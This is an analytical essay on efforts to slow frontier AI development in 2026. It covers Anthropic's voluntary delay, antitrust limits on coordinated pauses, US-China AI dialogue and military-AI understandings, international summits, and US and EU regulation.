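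The early signs of how patient Anthropic's shareholders will be are mixed. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning that news of the six-week delay came out, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise can't be put down to the essay. Investors at least didn't treat the delay as a disaster. The money from the sale also means Anthropic can survive a few months of lost revenue more easily than before. A longer delay, or one that let a competitor take its customers, would be a better test of shareholders' patience.

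Google has kept up its pace. It has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hassabis had endorsed pacing in September, but Google broke no promise, because Amodei's essay did not ask anyone to stop releasing models. Any company can endorse slower progress without changing its plans if the endorsement doesn't specify a number.

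Another comment on StanislavKrym's post gives the best defence of a company that keeps going. Suppose Anthropic thinks that AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if it gets there first, even in a hurry, and only a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks like a mistake. The argument is much weaker against merely slowing down. If more time would raise Anthropic's own chance of success to 90 per cent, and p is the chance that the delay lets a rival win, slowing down is better when

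0.9(1 − p) + 0.6p > 0.8,

which means when p is less than a third. A developer with a comfortable lead should therefore slow down, by its own reasoning, and one that is level with its rivals should not.

This fits what the companies did in 2026 fairly well. The same commenter suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI became more willing to slow down because they had made it harder for Chinese developers to copy them and worried less about rivals catching up. Alberto also thinks that these two companies now dominate the frontier. So the companies that made the most visible sacrifices had the most room to make them. But all the voluntary delays were short, and none depended on a rival doing the same, so they don't show that the companies could keep a mutual agreement. Felstead also notices a further weakness in the defence, which is that if every developer believes it is more careful than the others,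 they will all conclude that they should carry on.

Some evidence will come in January. If Anthropic's security still falls short and Google or OpenAI has taken the lead by then, Amodei will have to choose between extending the delay, as he said he would, and trying to catch up.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Competition law makes a joint pause risky for American companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead thinks a court could treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop and sell their products.

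The danger to public safety might not be an acceptable excuse. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that judges might treat catastrophic risks from AI more sympathetically, but a company would have to spend years in court to find out. If it lost, it could have to pay three times the damage it had caused.

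*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways in which developers could stop work after a model showed dangerous capabilities. Felstead's analysis suggests how risky each would be:

| How the pause works | What holds a developer to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Each developer decides for itself** | Public pressure | Low |
| **Developers agree to pause together** | Their agreement | High |
| **Each signs a contract with the same auditor** | The contracts | Somewhere in between |
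| **The law requires a pause** | Regulators and courts | Very low |

The private agreements most likely to hold are also the hardest to defend legally. A good agreement would set out when to pause, let companies check on each other and penalise cheating, but these terms would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had conspired. A law requiring such terms would solve most of this problem, since obeying a legal requirement isn't a conspiracy. Companies therefore have a respectable reason to ask for legislation instead of making a private deal, but also an excuse to wait for a law that may never come.

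#### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence was that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published the essay. They also cited the employees' letter of July.

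The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Hindustan Times' *Violates antitrust laws*, they complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. They will probably struggle to prove there was an agreement. The executives publicly endorsed a general idea without settling on a speed, a date or a penalty, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the plaintiffs sued. Still, if a few friendly posts can get a company sued, its lawyers will be nervous about anything more specific.

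Amodei had anticipated the difficulty in his September essay, where he asked the US government to mediate talks between developers, or at least allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. They may have been thinking of different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably admit evaluators or publish test results without an exemption, but a joint limit on how fast they improve their products is much riskier.

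Some critics consider the safety argument a ruse. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. Others read Amodei's September essay as marketing for the coming sale of shares, which Alberto mentions but sets aside. The timing was convenient, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* records that Anthropic had been asking since at least 2025 for official guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation were legal, so it didn't invent the request for its investors.

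Rowley's concern is still fair. Rivals who meet to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily end up discussing prices or customers. Felstead favors more cooperation on safety, but he opposes a general exemption for AI companies for this reason. He wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to say which kinds of cooperation they would allow, and on what conditions.

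### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar complaint after Amodei's second essay. He argued that rules for companies that can afford armies of lawyers would let established companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. He added that Amodei writes for pages about how to align AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

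Amodei replied to Sacks within days. He wrote that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He added that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. His November 2026 proposals would likewise apply only to frontier developers.

This answers the objection about small companies better than the one about challengers. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would hardly notice the new rules, but one that wanted to train a frontier model would have to obey them as soon as it did so. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earned $50 billion and 10 per cent for one that earned $500 million. But the challenger would already need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, so the rules alone would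 seldom keep it out.

The waiting period is hard to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead, because the company whose AI speeds up its research the most would lose the most time. With a 75-day wait, a developer whose new model doubled its speed would lose more than 37 days, while one whose model made it 20 per cent faster would lose about 12. If Anthropic's AI is as useful in its own research as METR's findings suggest, Anthropic is asking for a rule that would help its competitors catch up.

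Amodei's support for tighter chip controls is easier to explain by self-interest, because the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and put very little burden on Anthropic. OpenAI's proposal could work for or against its own interests. A company that reached an agreed limit first would have to wait while others caught up, but if going further required a breakthrough in monitoring AI, the richest developers would be best able to pay for the research.

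Even if the companies do stand to gain, the danger could still be real. DuPont stood to gain from the limit on CFCs, and the damage to the ozone layer was real. Governments could rely on independent scientists to judge that damage. Independent judgment is harder with AI because the companies hold most of the evidence about their most powerful models. METR, for example, had to rely on Anthropic's own records to estimate how fast Anthropic was moving.

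## What governments have agreed and refused

AI companies that want a common limit keep asking governments to impose it, and only governments could extend it to both American and Chinese developers. To count as an orderly policy, an agreement would have to cover every frontier developer, limit the pace of development or set safety conditions for it, let each side check that the other is complying, and hold even when one side could gain by cheating. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI and warn each other about accidents, but they did not agree to limit what their companies build.

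### Three agreements to hold a dialogue

Fudan University traces the US-China dialogue on AI to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco that their governments should hold talks. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round seems to have followed. Donald Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue again in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed again to set one up when Xi visited Washington in September.

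The U.S. and China described the September agreement in similar terms. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the White House's fact sheet. *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* (Li Yan, 2026) gives a Chinese account. Li directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank.

| | White House | Chinese account |
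|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| **Next meeting** | By November | In November |
| **Accidents** | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The one clear difference is over the name. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the phrase used by the US side", but the ministry itself kept using the term "artificial intelligence". The name hardly matters, but Washington reported an agreement when Beijing was apparently just being polite. This is a reason for caution when only one side reports an agreement, as happened in November.

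Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, The Straits Times still reported that the two governments had agreed in principle to explore the arrangement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

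In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions, because the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

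Shared tests could bring the two governments closer to agreement about the danger, but a government can learn how its rival tests models without learning the results.

#### What a warning is worth

An incident channel helps only if a warning changes what the other side believes. Suppose an AI agent running on American computers breaks into a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington ordered the attack. Suppose also that Washington would warn Beijing of 90 per cent of accidents, and would falsely report 20 per cent of deliberate attacks as accidents. Beijing should then lower its estimate to 9 per cent if it receives a warning, and raise it to 77 per cent if it doesn't.

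However, Washington can report only the accidents it knows about, and a company may need days to discover that its agents are responsible. If Washington reported only 40 per cent of accidents in time, a warning would lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack to 18 per cent and silence would raise it to 36 per cent, so Beijing would learn much less either way. A good channel between governments therefore depends on domestic rules that make companies report quickly. But the more reliable the warnings are, the more an unreported accident looks like an attack.

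### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent announced on CNBC that they had reached an agreement about AI in war. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

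These are two different limits. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck on its own would break the first but might not break the second. Being "involved" could mean approving every target or switching the system on and watching it.

China's published wording is more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows the official news agency Xinhua, Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He doesn't mention military decisions, so his statement alone doesn't show that the leaders discussed weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents the Chinese sentence alongside Bessent's claim.

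There seems to be no joint text that could settle the matter. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* drew on a Chinese account of the meeting and noted that the United States had yet to publish its own. The White House did not answer Frudd's request for more detail before his article appeared. Bessent may have accurately described what Xi said in private, and China may have chosen to publish only the general principle, but nobody could accuse China of breaking a promise it hasn't published.

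An earlier, narrower agreement is better documented. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that this appeared in both a White House statement and the Chinese government's summary. Bessent's version would cover far more weapons, if China accepts it.

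TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. It would be as hard to monitor as a ban on autonomous weapons. The agreement may also require little of either army. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition between them, and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

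An American law could make Washington's half of the promise more believable than a televised remark, because Beijing could read the law and see how American courts and senators enforced it. China has no independent courts or legislature that could offer Washington similar reassurance. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the US military adopts AI, but Congress hasn't passed either.

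Trump announced something broader on 20 November, telling reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), this was a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China. He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

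### What both sides refused

The day before he announced joint guardrails, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but would accept rules that he and Xi write themselves.

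Frudd reports that after the summit Trump told Fox News he wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition would probably rule out a low cap on training compute, since much of the value of AI companies depends on the expectation of better models.

Trump's usual argument against regulation is that it would let China catch up. This is a reasonable objection to a limit that binds only American companies, but one that bound Chinese companies equally would leave the American lead roughly unchanged. His remark on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins" is a more serious obstacle to an agreement. A government that believes this has little interest in a mutual limit while it is ahead, because it would be giving up a victory it expects. In the earlier calculation about cheating, inspections also had to be more reliable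 the more a state valued winning.

China's position on speed is harder to establish. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Xi didn't say so in public. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’* reports that he told Trump at the White House that they had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. He accepted that they would compete, but wanted the competition to be like a race in which each tries to catch up with the other, rather than a wrestling match that one must lose.

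Li describes AI as a prisoner's dilemma in which calls to slow down grow louder while everyone speeds up, and neither side will pause alone. Li also quotes China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, as saying that the country wanted to embrace new opportunities but to fit the brakes before setting off. This rejects unilateral restraint but leaves room for mutual restraint, and Li writes that much depends on whether the two countries can find a way to control the pace of development together. But Li doesn't speak for the government, and China offered no slowdown in its official statements after the Washington and Shenzhen meetings.

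Each side also sees the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent says the United States is obviously ahead and Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If each government thinks the other agreed to talk out of fear, each may expect to get better terms by waiting.

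#### The meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) gives the dates as 14 and 15 December. The United States, as host, has cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the main subjects are deregulation, energy and innovation in AI and other technologies. An official G20 limit on AI development therefore looks very unlikely.

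The leaders could make progress on their guardrails in a separate meeting, but trade will take up much of their time. Reuters expected that they would need to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides might prefer to build trust by starting with something easy. This may build trust, but Washington would learn little from Chinese soybean purchases about what Chinese developers are training.

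### From Bletchley to Delhi

Other governments have tried to bring the United States and China into wider agreements. At a summit hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including both rivals, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no limits, but it remains one of the few texts in which the United States and China jointly describe the danger. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

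Governments came closest to discussing limits at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed a statement agreeing to work on thresholds beyond which the risks of a frontier model would be severe. China attended but did not sign.

The next host, France, replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, this time including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance said at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite, that the text did not deal adequately with national security or give enough practical clarity about global governance.

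India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and focused it on growth, skills and access to the technology. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration. At the same event, Michael Kratsios, the leader of the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and Delhi as the subject moved from catastrophic risks to opportunities. The United States refused to sign a fairly mild text about inclusion in Paris but later signed one about growth in Delhi, which suggests that what governments were asked to endorse affected whether they would sign. The increase in signatories doesn't prove that a stricter text would have attracted fewer, because each host also chose what it wanted to discuss.

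### The United Nations and China's rival proposal

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel reviews research on AI's risks and benefits and reports every year, but it cannot recommend policies or cover military uses. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

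The panel can't inspect a company or limit a training run, but it could reduce uncertainty about where the danger begins. That uncertainty caused cooperation to break down in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. Climate negotiators have relied on a similar panel since 1988. It has helped governments agree on how much warming would be dangerous, but it hasn't made them cut emissions fast enough. The AI panel has a harder job, because companies don't have to show it their unreleased models.

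China has proposed its own organisation. Its premier, Li Qiang, presented a plan for global AI governance in Shanghai in July 2025, days after Trump published his AI Action Plan, according to *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone* (Cairns, 2025). Li complained that a few countries and companies held the key resources, and warned that technological controls would turn AI into an exclusive game. That November, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which could set governance rules and might be based in Shanghai, according to *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (Reuters, 2025).

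Xi's later proposals have mostly concerned access to AI. In July 2026 he offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. According to Asia Times, China agreed AI partnerships that July with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world.

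Many of these countries could benefit from cheap Chinese models, but hardly any could train a frontier model, so their membership would do little to restrain the race. The open-source models Xi wants to share are also the hardest to limit. Xi has called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI too. Such a system, run by his organisation, could be useful if the United States joined. But the United States opposes even the UN panel, so it would be unlikely to join a body based in Shanghai.

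The United States has also been forming smaller groups. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States and nine other countries had reportedly signed. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups, according to Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Beijing would presumably raise similar objections to the coalition of democracies that Amodei wants.

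Some middle powers would prefer global rules. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the APEC meeting that the lack of global governance on AI was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. Canada has respected researchers but little leverage, because its companies are not leading AI development.

One treaty on AI is legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it under Biden, but China has not signed. The treaty requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence or limit how capable AI may become, and it lets each country decide how to apply the treaty's principles to private companies.

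### What leaders can sign at home

Even a president who wanted a strict treaty might not be able to get one approved. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent, so 34 of the 100 can block a treaty. A president can make less formal agreements without the Senate, but the next president can abandon them just as easily. The current arrangement is fragile because it depends on both leaders staying in power. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and Trump leaves office in January 2029.

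Trump faces pressure from several directions. KJZZ describes Bessent as the more hawkish of two rival advisers, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling American chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job days before the Shenzhen meeting over a spying scandal that China calls a smear. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the affair could revive anti-China feeling in Washington. Democrats had already criticised the September summit and warned Trump not to loosen the rules on chip sales, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*.

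#### Federal and state rules

The federal government also lacks a general law that would let it hold frontier developers to a treaty. It has used export controls, approved some models before release and persuaded companies to sign a voluntary accord. That leaves it with few rules to offer in negotiations with China. The states have gone further in regulating developers, but the Constitution doesn't allow them to make treaties.

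In November 2025 Trump demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" for AI and warned that China would otherwise catch up easily, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Thinks China Can Beat US in the AI Race* (2025). That July, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

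A single federal law could make an agreement with China easier if it gave an agency the power to inspect developers and stop dangerous training runs, because a president could offer those controls in negotiations. An agreement could become harder if the law only cancelled the state laws, since the president would have less to offer than before.

#### Money and voters

Parts of the AI industry spent heavily to influence that choice. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger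 safeguards.

A fund that spread $100 million evenly over all 435 races for the House of Representatives would spend about $230,000 on each, too little to decide many of them. It can have more influence by spending millions against one opponent, because other legislators may then decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. The effect of this money is hard to measure because nobody can easily count the bills that politicians never propose.

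Polls show public support for rules on AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development. That October, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a poll in which 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe.

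Neither question covered what people would give up. A voter may support slower AI in a survey and then choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. The answers are also little evidence of how people view a pact with China, since a person can want strict rules for American companies and still not trust Beijing to keep its word.

Voters seem to care more about data centres because they can see the buildings and worry about electricity bills. KJZZ reports that voters of both parties showed they opposed unchecked construction in the November 2026 elections, in which Trump's Republicans lost ground. It also reports that Trump announced the joint guardrails while facing criticism over a growing number of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Domestic politics may therefore have both pushed him towards an agreement and limited what he could accept.

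Chinese leaders probably feel less public pressure to slow AI development. An Edelman survey published in November 2025 found that 87 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans, according to IBTimes UK. People in China may be more careful about criticising a technology that their government promotes, but that alone does not easily explain a gap of 55 points.

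#### Laws that point the other way

Some American legislators have passed or proposed binding rules despite financial pressure and the race with China. In September 2025, California enacted a law that requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. New York followed in December with a law that gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents. These laws don't limit the pace of development, but they could supply the prompt reports that an incident channel with China would need, if the states passed them on.

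In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. A company that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. Members of both parties therefore want binding rules, but the bill has only two sponsors, and a treaty could need 67 Senate votes.

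The European Union has a binding law on AI but has already postponed part of it. Its AI Act was supposed to impose duties from August 2026 on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Companies complained about the burden, and the technical standards they needed weren't ready. In July 2026 an amending law delayed these duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, as The National Law Review reported.

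The delay is probably evidence that competition wears down regulation, as is often argued, but it did not affect the part of the AI Act that matters most for the race. Since August 2025, developers that sell general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union have had to assess and reduce the models' most serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. American and Chinese developers also have to comply if they want European customers.

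### How the agreements score

This table applies the four conditions to each agreement, and includes the AI Act because 27 countries adopted it together.

| | Coverage | Limits | Checking | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US–China dialogue and incident channel (2026)** | Both leading countries | None | Each side would report its own incidents | Weak: the first dialogue met once |
| **Human control of nuclear weapons (2024)** | Both leading countries | One use of AI | None | Moderate: both governments published it |
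| **Human involvement in military decisions (2026)** | Both, if China confirms it | Some uses of AI, not yet defined | None | Weak: it rests on Bessent's account |
| **AI summit declarations (2023–2026)** | Wide, but the signatories change | None | None | Weak: each host changes the aim |
| **UN panel and dialogue (2025)** | Wide, but the US objects | None | Published research only | Moderate: the General Assembly can renew it |
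| **China's proposed organisation** | Probably not the US | None yet | None yet | Unknown |
| **Council of Europe treaty (2024)** | The US signed, China did not | Human rights rules, no limit on pace | Reports by governments | Binding on countries that ratify it |
| **EU AI Act (2024)** | Developers that sell in the EU | Safety conditions, no limit on pace | Regulators can demand documents and test models | Binding, but the EU can amend it |

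The AI Act scores best because it is a law that regulators can enforce with fines. It can't bind a developer that gives up the European market, and it mainly governs models that companies offer to customers. A company might escape most of the Act if it kept a powerful model in-house to speed up its own research, which is the use of AI that worries Amodei most.

The agreements between Washington and Beijing include the two countries that any serious limit would need, but they contain almost nothing that can be checked. They can still have some value. The Cold War hotline of 1963 didn't limit any weapons either, but it gave leaders a way to explain themselves in later crises. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the two presidents. By that standard, it would be more useful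 for both governments to publish identical texts that define an incident and set a deadline for reporting it than to make another announcement of guardrails, and neither would have to slow its AI development to do so.
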